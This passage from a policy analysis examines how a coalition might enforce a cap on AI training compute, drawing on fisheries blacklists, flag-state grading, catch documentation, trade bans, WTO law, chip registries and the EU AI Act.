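Location checks are more promising against smuggling. In the method Belfield describes, a trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Someone cheating can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows. The check does not reveal what the chip is computing. It would expose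 a chip smuggled from Norway to a haven, but not flag one that the haven bought lawfully before falling out with the coalition.

A chip that needs regular permission to work would be the closest equivalent to a ship that has to call at port. Belfield describes a small security processor that would require a fresh digital certificate at intervals. Without one, the main chip would slow down or stop. A coalition could then refuse a certificate, as a port refuses fuel, wherever the chip was. But buyers would dislike giving a foreign government this power over their data centres, and some would prefer a Chinese chip without such a lock.

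The technology was not ready when Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025. They cited an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state's covert attempts to defeat them, and they knew of no significant progress since. Chips with the new features would then have to replace the old ones. Adding the features to existing chips might be quicker, perhaps one to two years, but only if the coalition already knew where the chips were. An owner could also refuse to install new firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Inspectors could visit a building inside the coalition and insist on installation, but in a non-party they could enter only if the host state let them in.

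## Blacklists of vessels, firms and states

Port inspectors rely partly on published lists of offenders, which let an official in one port act on what a patrol saw in another ocean. Regional fisheries bodies list vessels, the Paris Memorandum grades flag states, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, lists countries.

### Putting a vessel on a list

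Thirteen regional organisations keep or share lists of vessels, according to TMT's *Welcome to the Combined IUU Fishing Vessel List*, the front page of a site on which a Norwegian non-profit merges them. The tuna bodies among them use much the same procedure, as ISSF's *Combatting IUU Fishing* (2022), a review for a seafood sustainability foundation, found. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) follows these steps under WCPFC's *Conservation and Management Measure 2019-07* (2019):

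1. A member nominates a vessel, with documents, at least 70 days before the compliance committee meets. It also notifies the flag state.
2. The commission's director circulates a draft list at least 55 days before the meeting, including to non-members with vessels on it, and asks them to warn the owners.
3. The flag state can reply with evidence of its own.
4. The committee drops the vessel if the flag state shows that it fished lawfully, that the flag state has taken effective action against it, or that the flag state has settled the case with the accuser. It also drops the vessel if the accuser never notified the flag state.
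5. The full commission adopts the final list at its annual meeting.

Catch reports, trade statistics and port records count as evidence. The commission presumes that a vessel has engaged in IUU fishing if, for example, it catches tuna in the commission's area without being on the commission's register of authorised vessels. The list can therefore include vessels under non-party flags.

Members must then deny the vessel port services, ban imports of its catch and stop their own ships from supplying it. They must also refuse to charter it or give it their flag, so its owner has to look for a flag from a state outside the commission. To get a vessel off the list, its flag state has to show, for instance, that it has punished the offence or that a new owner has no connection with the old one. Members have 40 days to decide.

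A vessel can stay on a blacklist after changing its name. In 2019 the South Pacific fisheries body kept the factory ship *Damanzaihao* on its list after the ship became the *Vladivostok 2000*, and warned China, Panama and the Cook Islands for assisting it (Saving Seafood, 2019). But enforcement can be poor. The WCPFC listed the *Yu Fong 168* in December 2009, yet the vessel landed fish at Phuket, Thailand, in 2013, according to the notes to the current list (WCPFC, 2025).

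That list has four vessels for 2026, and SPRFMO, which keeps the South Pacific list, reports one vessel on it. According to TMT, most offenders never appear on any list, so short lists do not show that illegal fishing is rare. It explains that the offence may have gone undetected or unproven, the fishery may lie outside every regional body's remit, members may have failed to agree, or a state may already have punished the vessel.

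### Grading flags by formula

Nobody nominates a flag for the Paris Memorandum's lists. The organisation counts how often inspectors detained each flag's ships over three years and compares the count with two limits, which Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) defines:

upper limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

lower limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

N is the number of inspections and p is the 7 percent detention rate that the organisation tolerates. The value of z is 1.645, which corresponds to 95 percent certainty, and 0.5 is a small correction because detentions come in whole numbers. A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list, and the rest go on the grey list.

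Inspectors examined ships under Cameroon's flag 138 times between 2023 and 2025 and detained them 44 times, according to Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). At 7 percent, Np is 9.66 and the square root is about 3.0, so the upper limit is

9.66 + 0.5 + 1.645 × 3.0 = 15.1.

Cameroon had nearly three times as many detentions as that. The organisation ranks black-listed flags by raising the tolerated rate in steps of three percentage points and repeating the calculation. Cameroon still exceeds the limit at 25 percent, the seventh rate in the series, but not at 28 percent, the eighth. This gives it an "excess factor" of 7.14, the worst of any flag. Liberia, with 276 detentions in 6,319 inspections, is comfortably on the white list.

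The current lists run from July 2026 to July 2027, with 40 flags on the white list, 19 on the grey and 10 on the black. A flag's grade affects the risk profile of every ship that flies it, so ships with a poorly graded flag face more frequent inspections and, after repeated detentions, the port bans described earlier. A flag state can get off the black list by improving or expelling its worst ships and waiting for old detentions to drop out of the three-year count.

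The formula leaves little room for favouritism, but it needs at least 30 inspections to grade a registry. RUSI names eight small registries that have served sanctioned tankers. Cameroon, Comoros and Tanzania are on the black list and Sierra Leone is on the grey list, but Gambia, Honduras, Mongolia, and São Tomé and Príncipe are on neither because Paris inspectors checked too few of their ships. A registry whose customers avoid European and Canadian ports can therefore escape a bad grade.

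### Listing whole countries

FATF judges a country's laws and how well they work, using evaluations by experts from other governments. A poor result or a nomination by another member can bring the country under closer review. If the country does not correct the main faults in time, FATF's members can put it on the grey list, formally "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", with an agreed plan of reforms. The country comes off the list after it completes the plan and a visiting team confirms the changes.

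FATF asks governments to make their banks examine transactions with the few countries on the black list more closely, and in the worst cases to take countermeasures. FATF cannot fine anyone, but a listed country suffers because foreign banks become warier of customers from there, including honest ones.

RUSI proposes that these evaluations also cover ship registries. FATF's standards already require countries to carry out UN sanctions on the financing of weapons of mass destruction, and North Korean ships have exploited lax registries to evade such sanctions. The case is weaker for Russian oil, because Western governments, rather than the UN, imposed the sanctions on it.

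### A number that survives a new name

Because owners rename blacklisted vessels, a useful list needs an identifier that they can't change. For ships this is the seven-digit IMO number. It stays the same through every change of name, flag and owner, and larger ships must display it permanently on the hull or superstructure, as IMO explains.

The Southern Indian Ocean fisheries body lists the *Antony* for supporting another listed vessel. The ship has had at least three earlier names and five earlier flags (SIOFA, 2026), but its IMO number has remained 7236634. The last digit helps catch typing errors. It must match the last digit of the sum found by multiplying the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 respectively and adding the results, which here is 124.

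IMO numbers have been compulsory since 1996 for cargo ships of 300 gross tonnes or more and passenger ships of 100 or more. They are still voluntary for fishing vessels under the December 2025 rules (IMO, 2025), although some regional fisheries bodies require them. Only one of the four vessels on the WCPFC's list has an IMO number.

FAO's Global Record, a database of fishing vessels and the ships that serve them, has the same gap. When it opened to the public in 2018, it accepted only vessels with an IMO number, according to EU IUU Coalition (2022). It also depends on governments for its data. FAO's *GRWG7 Draft Report* records that in March 2024 the database's expert group called on governments to keep uploading and updating their entries, because port officials who exchange inspection reports under the PSMA need to know which vessel they are discussing.

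A permanent number does not prevent fraud either. Fraudsters have sent the IMO forged documents to obtain numbers, and some ships broadcast another vessel's identity, according to the IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*.

### Sanctioned tankers and false flags

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments have used blacklists on a large scale against the "shadow fleet", the ageing tankers that carry Russian and Iranian oil in defiance of sanctions. In 2025, RUSI estimated that about 700 vessels had been sanctioned in the previous year.

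Careful registries responded by removing vessels. Panama has removed more than 650 since 2019. Liberia struck off tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, but Gabon quickly registered them. In July 2025, Britain and the EU sanctioned the private company in the United Arab Emirates that ran Gabon's register. Thirteen registries had joined an arrangement for sharing information about ships, but the others had no obligation to join.

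As more registries turned these ships away, some owners began claiming flags they had no right to fly. A ship may keep flying a flag after its registration has ended, or its owner may buy a certificate from a fake national registry online. The IMO marks such ships in its database when a government reports them.

| Date | Ships marked as flying a false flag |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | 110 |
| 9 January 2025 | 223 |
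| End of 2025 | 470 |
| April 2026 | 529 |
| 25 November 2026 | 587 |

The two earliest figures come from Lloyd's List, the next two from The Maritime Executive's *Russia Expedites Vessel Registrations as EU Cracks Down on Shadow Fleet* and the latest from Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). Better reporting probably explains part of the rise, and the count includes ships unconnected to sanctioned oil. Naftemporiki's *False flags and fraudulent registries on the rise* reports that Windward, a maritime data company, used tankers' own broadcasts to count about 285 under fraudulent or unknown registries at the end of 2025, almost 45 percent more than a year before. Windward estimates that about 90 percent of the tankers using fraudulent registries are under Western sanctions, so sanctions are very likely the main reason for these false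 flags.

A false flag leaves a ship open to boarding. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that an EU naval force boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea on 1 December 2026 and confirmed that it was stateless. Governments have also begun to pursue the sellers of false flags. In November the United States sanctioned people and companies that it accused of running fake registries for Iran's fleet, according to *U.S. Targets Fraudulent Ship Registries Used by Iran’s Shadow Fleet* (Schuler, 2026).

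Some tankers have moved to a genuine flag whose state is willing to protect them. gCaptain reported early in 2026 that nearly 70 had switched to Russia's flag since May 2025, 40 of them after American, British and French forces began seizing or boarding tankers in December 2025. Russia had earlier benefited from keeping its distance from these ships, as RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* explains, but it was running out of other flags to use. On 3 December 2026, President Putin ordered faster registration for large ships that Russian interests own or charter.

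Listing has therefore made these tankers' business riskier and deprived them of the better flags, but it has not stopped the trade. It has also pushed some ships towards the government with the strongest interest in protecting them. A company on an AI blacklist could similarly turn to a government that wants its models.

### What an AI blacklist would name

A fishing vessel is convenient to blacklist because the ship that catches the fish also carries an identification number and needs to use ports. For a forbidden AI training run, a coalition would have to choose among several targets to list.

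| Target | Lasting identity | How a listed party could escape | What members could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Its location | Move the chips to another building | Chips, repairs and software |
| Company | Weak, since a new subsidiary takes days to form | Rent through a new name | Cloud contracts and chips |
| Chip | Strong, if the maker gives it a unique ID | Keep it offline or falsify the sale records | Software updates and permission to operate |
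| Host state | Permanent | Reform, or find a supplier outside the coalition | Chip exports |

Inspectors can find a large data centre again because it does not move, but its address does not identify the tenant. A developer can rent through a new subsidiary, although a famous company with thousands of staff would find it harder to hide than the owner of a single trawler. A chip could have the most reliable identity of all, but blacklisting it would be the least useful, because the same rented chip could train a forbidden model in March and analyse hospital scans for another tenant in April.

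Only a host state cannot change its identity. But a coalition could not grade host states with the Paris formula. Few countries would have 30 training runs near the cap in three years, and tolerating a 7 percent violation rate makes no sense if a single forbidden run could be dangerous. The coalition would have to judge each country's laws and inspectors, as FATF does.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose something close to this. An International AI Organization would certify states, rather than companies or projects, for meeting minimum oversight standards. Members could refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified states. A state might also have to write these restrictions into law to keep its own certificate, so a government that exempted a friendly haven would risk its own access to chips.

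Under certification, unlike a blacklist, a new haven would start without a certificate, and members could withhold chips without anyone having to prove an offence. This would be much faster than listing, but a poor country with no AI industry and no inspectors would also start without a certificate. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could monitor companies on behalf of such states. Their scheme excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, so a company might escape it by working for an army.

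### A register of AI chips

Trager and colleagues also recommend exploring an ownership registry for specialised AI hardware, with a unique ID for each piece, so that governments can see how much computing capacity each owner has. Belfield's plan for chips begins with the same idea. The ID would stay with the chip when it changed owners, as an IMO number stays with a ship.

Such a registry would be useful even if nobody blacklisted a chip. Suppose sellers report 50,000 chips delivered to one country and inspectors can find only 47,000 there. If the missing 3,000 were as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about ten days. Inspectors could look up the missing chips' serial numbers and last known owners in the registry. The registry would be far larger than any register of ships, since one large run can use 100,000 chips.

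A chip's identity can also be harder to forge than a ship's painted number. Each of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips contains a unique secret key that it can use to prove to a distant server that it is genuine. But a patrol boat can read a ship's number from outside, whereas reading a chip's ID requires entering the building or getting a connection from the chip's owner. Fraudsters could also falsify the records, as they have with ships, by inventing a buyer or reporting working chips as scrap.

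Location checks, which use a chip's response time to estimate its distance, would help keep the records accurate. In December 2025, Nvidia announced that it had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed to make location checks compulsory for exported advanced chips. If every registered chip had to report, inspectors would at least have a reason to visit when one stopped reporting. In late 2026, however, Washington and Nvidia were restricting access by cruder means, through the licensing rule and the pause in shipments to South-East Asia. Both affect whole groups of customers and do not depend on tracing individual chips.

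### Keeping politics out of the list

Governments can use a blacklist to punish rivals and protect friends. For example, in fisheries bodies that decide by consensus, a state can block the listing of its own vessel. In 2026 members of the North Pacific fisheries body's compliance committee could not agree on a case, so the committee sent it to the commission (NPFC 2026). The ISSF review recommends excluding flag states from decisions about their own vessels.

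Honest mistakes also do harm. NPFC (2026) records that the same committee asked the commission to remove photographs of properly authorised Chinese vessels from the existing list and to correct any descriptions based on them.

The WCPFC's procedure guards against both problems. The accuser has to document its case and notify the flag state, which can respond before a decision is made. Members must apply the penalties without discrimination. They may not impose their own trade measures on a vessel that is only on a draft or provisional list, or that has been removed from the final one. The rules set the conditions for removal, so a government cannot add new ones later.

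An AI coalition could copy most of this, but not the timetable. The WCPFC requires nominations at least 70 days before its committee meets, and the full commission decides even later. A 29-day training run could finish long before then. The coalition would therefore need some power to act on suspicion, which the WCPFC's rules mostly don't allow. For example, members might suspend chip deliveries and cloud contracts for 30 days based on documented evidence, with the suspension lapsing unless a vote confirmed it. This would stop a training run on computing rented inside the coalition, but not one on chips that a haven already owned.

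Voting rules would be harder to settle. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. If listing required the consent of both, each could keep its partners off the list. Barring a host state from voting on its own listing would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but neither country is likely to accept that rule for itself.

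## Making market access depend on compliance

A blacklisted vessel can still make money as long as somebody buys its fish. Even a government with no authority over the vessel can decide what enters its own market, and since the 1990s several governments have refused fish caught outside the rules. Those governments impose a market-access condition, which means sellers may offer a product in the country only if its producer met stated standards.

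### What a refusal does to the price

In *Market Denial and International Fisheries Regulation*, Calley (2012) argues for market denial on the grounds that producers stop producing what nobody will buy. Calley considers it the most effective tool against IUU fleets beyond national waters and, for most practical purposes, the only one.

Usually some buyers remain, so a refusal works mainly by lowering the price. Suppose toothfish sells for $10,000 a tonne and a vessel outside the rules spends $6,000 to catch that much. The owner makes $4,000. If the main importing countries refuse the fish and the remaining buyers pay 25 percent less, the owner receives $7,500 and makes $1,500. Profit has fallen by more than 60 percent, but the vessel still has a reason to sail. It stops only when

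P × (1 − d) < c,

where P is the normal price, d is the discount on refused fish and c is the cost of catching it. Here the discount would have to exceed 40 percent.

The discount on fish that some countries refuse to import grows with those countries' share of world demand. It also depends on whether their customs officers can tell that fish from other fish.

### The tuna bans of the 1990s

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) was well placed to try this with bluefin tuna. Japan, a member, imported about 90 percent of the world's harvest, so sellers had few other buyers if Japan refused their fish. Members also knew which flags the fish came from, because every bluefin shipment they imported had to carry a statistical document.

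In 1994 ICCAT adopted a plan for dealing with states whose vessels undermined its bluefin rules, and the next year it identified Belize, Honduras and Panama as such states. According to ICCAT (1996), observers had seen Belizean and Honduran vessels in the Mediterranean during the closed season, when bluefin spawn, and import documents showed significant exports. Belize had not answered ICCAT's requests to cooperate, while Honduras had sent a limited response and taken no action. ICCAT recommended that members ban imports of all Atlantic bluefin products from both countries until it decided that their fishing complied with its rules. It passed a similar measure against Panama.

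The US National Marine Fisheries Service carried out all three bans through a rule, NMFS (1997). None of the three countries was selling bluefin to the United States at the time, so the American bans mainly supported Japan's.

Panama joined ICCAT in 1998, and ICCAT (1999) lifted its ban. Belize and Honduras resisted longer, and the commission extended their bans to swordfish and then, in 2000, to bigeye tuna. Honduras joined in 2001, and ICCAT (2001) reopened members' markets to its bluefin and swordfish. ICCAT (2002) acknowledged that Belize had begun broad reforms and removed many of the offending vessels from its register.

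Meanwhile, ICCAT was banning fish from other flags. Its bigeye measure of 2000 also covered Cambodia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines (ICCAT 2002). NMFS's *Atlantic Highly Migratory Species; Atlantic Trade Restrictive Measures* carried out ICCAT's next round of decisions, which lifted bans on Belize and Honduras and imposed them on Sierra Leone, Bolivia and Georgia. A later rule, NMFS's *Atlantic Highly Migratory Species; Lifting Trade Restrictive Measures*, ended the American bans on Cambodia, Equatorial Guinea and Sierra Leone.

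| State | Fish covered | First ban agreed | Last ban lifted | Joined ICCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | Bluefin | 1996 | 1999 | 1998 |
| Honduras | Bluefin, swordfish, bigeye | 1996 | 2002 | 2001 |
| Belize | Bluefin, swordfish, bigeye | 1996 | 2002 | 2005 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Bluefin, bigeye | 1999 | 2004 | Already a member |
| Cambodia | Bigeye | 2000 | 2004 | No |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Bigeye | 2000 | 2002 | 2006 |
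| Sierra Leone | Bluefin, swordfish, bigeye | 2002 | 2004 | 2008 |
| Bolivia | Bigeye | 2002 | 2011 | No |
| Georgia | Bigeye | 2003 | 2011 | No |

The years are those of ICCAT's decisions, which members put into effect later.

Five of the eight non-members eventually joined. That is a good result for a body that had relied on requests for years, although some may have joined partly to obtain catch quotas. Judging from the table, owners also seem to have moved from one flag to the next as each lost its market. Bolivia is landlocked, so its vessels in the Atlantic could not have come from a coastal fleet of its own. But the bans alone do not prove that the same vessels moved.

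Bolivia and Georgia had little to lose from an American ban. Courthouse News reported that neither had been sending Atlantic bigeye to the United States, and American officials expected neither to try once the ban ended. ICCAT's members also began to refuse fish from individual blacklisted vessels, whatever flag they flew.

### A document for every toothfish

CCAMLR, the Antarctic fisheries commission, took a different approach to toothfish. Since May 2000 its members have required papers for each catch, whichever flag the vessel flies and whether it fished inside or outside the commission's waters. The papers follow the fish from the vessel to the importer:

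1. The flag state authorises the vessel to fish and supplies it with numbered catch documents.
2. The captain records where and when the crew caught the fish, and how much.
3. Before landing, the captain sends these details to the flag state. If they match the vessel's authorisation, the flag state issues a confirmation number.
4. A port official compares the landed weight with the document and signs it.
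5. An exporter who ships part of the catch obtains a validated export document for that weight.
6. The importer presents the papers to customs, and a participating country turns away toothfish that arrives without them.

A vessel cannot complete the first step if its flag state does not take part. Its owner can then sell the catch only in countries that do not require papers, or to dealers willing to disguise the fish.

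Traders' reports from the first years suggested that undocumented toothfish sold for perhaps 20 to 30 percent less than documented fish. These reports were not a systematic survey of prices, and part of the discount may have reflected poorer handling rather than missing documents. In the example above, a discount of that size would cut the owner's profit by half to three-quarters.

The scheme is vulnerable because much of the evidence comes from the captain and the flag state, and both may profit from a false statement. Soon after it began, vessels reported remarkably large catches from the western Indian Ocean, just outside the commission's boundary. Scientists doubted that so many toothfish lived there and suspected that crews had poached much of the catch in Antarctic waters. Forged documents also appeared, and Hong Kong, a substantial buyer, went for years without applying the scheme.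 Tyler's 2006 law article, *Saving Fisheries on the High Seas*, lists the toothfish documents among several systems that had "proven easy to manipulate".

CCAMLR responded with satellite tracking and electronic documents, which are harder to forge or use twice. Its estimates of the illegal and unregulated catch fell from more than 30,000 tonnes in the 1996–97 season to roughly a tenth of that by the mid-2000s. The documents probably contributed to the decline, but naval patrols, arrests and port refusals all increased in the same period, and poachers had already depleted some of the best grounds.

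### Yellow and red cards

The European Union's regulation on illegal fishing, adopted in 2008 and in effect since January 2010, combines documents for each catch with judgments about countries. Most wild-caught sea fish entering the EU needs a catch certificate, in which the vessel's flag state confirms that the crew followed the applicable laws and conservation rules. Fish processed at a factory in another country also needs a statement linking the product to the original certificates.

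A certificate proves little if the flag state signs anything its shipowners ask for. The European Commission therefore examines flag states too, along with countries' conduct as coastal, port and market states. If it finds serious failings, it issues a formal warning, known as a yellow card, and proposes reforms. Trade continues during this stage. A country that does not improve can receive a red card, after which EU members refuse fish caught by its vessels. EU owners then may not reflag their vessels there or buy fishing vessels from it. If a country reforms, the Commission withdraws the warning or the ban, which is known as a green card.

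At the start of 2025, Cambodia, Cameroon, Comoros, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Trinidad and Tobago had red cards. Ecuador, Ghana, Liberia, Panama, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Senegal, Sierra Leone and Vietnam had yellow ones.

The threat seems to work best on countries that sell a lot of fish to Europe. Thailand received a yellow card in April 2015 and replaced its 1947 fisheries law within the year. It also introduced vessel tracking and inspections of boats entering and leaving port, and the Commission withdrew the card in January 2019. Sri Lanka lost access to the EU market in early 2015 and regained it in June 2016 after strengthening its controls. Cambodia, which sold little fish to Europe, has had a red card since 2014, even though its foreign-owned fleet shrank. Petrossian and colleagues linked that decline to the EU's action.

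Trade figures are a poor measure of whether the cards work. A yellow card doesn't change import rules, so exports may stay the same even when the warning succeeds. After a red card, exports may fall because the fishing has stopped, or because the same boats now sell to Asia or fly another flag. Four Korean trawlers, for example, reappeared as Somali vessels after Korea's yellow card.

Reforms can also fade. Five of the nine states in the tuna table later received EU cards: Panama, Belize, Cambodia, Saint Vincent and Sierra Leone. Panama received two yellow cards more than a decade after it joined ICCAT and regained its market access. By late 2024, Thai legislators were working to loosen parts of the law that had satisfied the Commission.

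For most of the system's history, the certificates were on paper, and importers could present the same one in different EU countries with little chance that anyone would notice. An EU-wide electronic system became compulsory only in January 2026.

### A sanction that Washington seldom uses

The United States also judges fishing states. It imports more fish and other aquatic animals than any other single country, with 17 percent of world imports by value in 2022, according to FAO. A separate American programme requires importers to keep records tracing seafood back to the harvest, but only for certain species.

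*Unilateral Trade Measures and the Importance of Defining IUU Fishing* (Honniball, 2020) describes a three-step US process. Officials identify a country in a biennial report to Congress, then consult its government about what needs to change. In the next report they certify whether it has done enough, and a negative certification can close US ports and markets to the country's vessels and fish.

Nearly every country has received a positive certification. Mexico received a negative one over illegal fishing in 2017, and the United States denied port access to Mexican vessels that fished in the Gulf of Mexico. China, which officials had identified in 2009, took corrective measures and received a positive certification in 2011. The number of certifications can't show whether the threat is so effective that the United States rarely has to carry it out, or whether officials accept modest promises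 to avoid a trade dispute.

The system's definition of IUU fishing also has a gap, because it generally does not cover illegal fishing in another country's waters. The 2019 report described alleged offences by Chinese vessels off Argentina, Senegal, Ecuador and several other countries, but officials could not use those allegations to begin the procedure. An AI law that barred models trained in breach of the host state's rules would have the same problem, since a haven would have no such rules.

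### Exclusion compared with persuasion

*Fishing under Flags of Convenience* (DeSombre 2005) compares these trade measures with the older method of urging flag states to join fisheries treaties. Persuasion had little success, but refusing imports had much more effect. Some flag states joined the agreements, and others stopped their ships from fishing. Even a ship that ignored the rules could have fewer places to sell its catch.

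The tuna bans fit this finding well. ICCAT had encouraged Belize and Honduras to comply for years without result, and both changed course after losing their markets. But ICCAT kept up its persuasion during the bans, inviting the banned states to meetings and telling them what they had to do to get the bans lifted. Bans with no way back, which ICCAT never tried, might have produced less reform and more smuggling.

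DeSombre also wrote before the longer record was available. States that reformed under pressure later needed new warnings, and the bans on Bolivia and Georgia lasted for years. The evidence supports her claim that exclusion changes what flag states do, but it gives less support to the idea that exclusion protects fish, because a displaced boat can keep fishing under a flag that nobody has banned yet.

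### What trade law allows

A government can close its market without proving that the flag state broke a fisheries treaty. Honniball classifies these measures as retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. Countermeasures are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, and they require a prior violation by the other state. Conditions on market access can therefore apply to states that have not joined the treaty, as long as the importing country meets its own obligations under trade law.

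The main obligations come from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It requires them to treat similar goods from all other members equally and generally forbids import bans. Article XX allows exceptions, including one for measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. Under its opening words, which trade lawyers call the chapeau, a government may not use an exception for arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, or as disguised protection for its own industry.

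The leading case on these words concerned a US law protecting sea turtles. The law required American shrimp boats to fit their nets with a device that lets turtles escape, and it barred shrimp from countries without comparable protection. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO. In October 1998 its Appellate Body accepted that turtles are an exhaustible resource and that the ban related to their conservation. It found a sufficient connection with the United States because the turtles migrate through American waters.

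The United States still lost because of how it applied the law. It expected other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, whatever their conditions. It had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four complainants, and it had given the complainants less time to adapt. It also turned away shrimp caught with the approved device if the country they came from had no certificate. Countries that failed certification received no proper hearing or written reasons.

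The United States kept the ban but changed the procedure. It began accepting programmes comparable in effect, offered technical help and opened talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia challenged the revised system, and in October 2001 the Appellate Body upheld it for as long as the United States continued its efforts to reach an agreement.

Tyler reads the two rulings as an endorsement of environmental trade measures and argues that fisheries bodies should use more of them. "Endorsement" is a little strong, because the first version of the ban failed. Still, the rulings give a fisheries body good reason to expect that a fair and flexible ban would survive, particularly if the body had first tried to negotiate. Complaints have also become harder to finish since December 2019, when the Appellate Body lost its quorum, because a losing government can now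 stall a case by appealing.

AI would need a different exception, because a model is not a natural resource. GATT also allows measures "necessary" to protect human life or health, which is a harder test than "relating to" conservation. A coalition would have to show that the danger was real and that no less restrictive measure would be enough. GATS, the corresponding agreement for services, covers those sold over the internet and has similar exceptions, including one for protecting public order against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to society. Governments could also invoke national security, but a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that panels can review such claims.

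### Certified countries and barred products

Trager and colleagues want to apply market conditions to AI by certifying states. They propose withholding the chips used for training from uncertified states. Members would also admit an AI product only if every jurisdiction in its supply chain was certified. This rule would extend to goods that merely incorporate AI, as a ban on illegal fish extends to a ready meal containing illegally caught toothfish.

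To earn a certificate, a state would have to write the organisation's standards into law and be able to enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system with three parts:

- models above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP
- companies that use more than a set amount of computation
- data centres above a size such as 1,000 specialised chips

Operators of licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Scher and colleagues' draft would instead prohibit training above the same threshold, but a certifying body could add a prohibition to its standards without changing the rest of the scheme.

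Aviation is the closest model. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits states, and national governments decide which flights to admit. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country does not meet international standards. Trager and colleagues also cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that most treaties fail to produce their intended effects and that those enforced through trade and finance were the most likely to succeed.

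Bans on fish imports are often weakly enforced because each importing country would like the others to bear the cost. Trager and colleagues propose to make enforcement a condition of certification. Suppose a member trades $2 billion of AI products a year with a haven and $50 billion with other members. Without the condition, it could keep trading with the haven and leave the ban to everyone else. Under the proposal, doing so would cost it the $50 billion. None of the tuna bans put an importing country at risk of losing its trade with other members in this way.

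The same arrangement could fall apart. If the largest markets left and the member's trade with the remaining states fell to $1 billion, the member would do better to leave too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of a few key markets could set off a chain of departures like this, and that founding states would need more political will to accept the strict version.

The shrimp ruling raises another problem, because country-wide certificates shut out careful companies in uncertified countries, much as the first American rule shut out turtle-safe shrimp. A coalition would have a stronger legal case if it also admitted models from individual companies that let the international organisation monitor them, even if their host state was uncertified. But a haven could then keep its best-known companies in business without reforming.

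### The EU AI Act and training abroad

The EU AI Act of 2024 already makes part of this approach law. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based or where it trained the model. It also covers some AI systems run from abroad if people use their output in the EU. A foreign provider of a general-purpose model normally has to appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact.

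The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model from the market. These powers took effect in August 2026.

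A company that wants European customers cannot escape these duties by training in Malaysia or Brazil. But the Act sets conditions for selling a large model and does not prohibit training one. To enforce a compute cap in the same way, the EU would have to ban the sale of any model whose training exceeded the cap.

Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, takes the same approach to copyright. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and under the recital this duty applies wherever the copying for training took place. The stated aim is to keep a company from gaining an advantage in the EU by following lower standards elsewhere. But a recital cannot create a duty by itself, and copyright law is traditionally territorial, so lawyers disagree about how far the Act's binding article on copyright policies applies to training abroad.

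A company can also respond by staying out of the market. In 2024 Meta decided not to release its new multimodal models in the EU and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Its main complaint was about data protection rather than the AI Act, but a developer would face the same choice if market access depended on compliance. Withdrawal usually lowers profits for a fishing firm that loses its main buyer, but for a developer with customers across the world it may mean a delay in one region.

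### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

English copyright law had no equivalent of recital 106, and the High Court case *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) showed the consequences. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued Stability for allegedly training its text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's photographs without permission. According to the Irish law firm William Fry, the training had run on an Amazon computing cluster outside the United Kingdom. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned that part of its claim, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains.

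Getty then relied on a British rule about imports. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that an imported article is an "infringing copy" if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that training Stable Diffusion in Britain would have infringed its rights, and that the imported model was therefore an infringing copy. The rule depends on how the law would have treated the same production at home, and a market condition on AI would have to use a very similar test.

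The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could count as an "article", but held that an infringing copy must be a copy. Getty had not argued that Stable Diffusion contained or stored its pictures (Complete Music Update), so the claim failed. Gringras and Righini (2025) concluded in *Sidley Discusses the UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* that companies training outside the UK "face little legal threat inside it".

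That conclusion may not last. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point with "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software, according to Tobitt (2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026. A win for Getty would let copyright owners act against some models trained abroad, but it would not revive the abandoned claim about the training itself.

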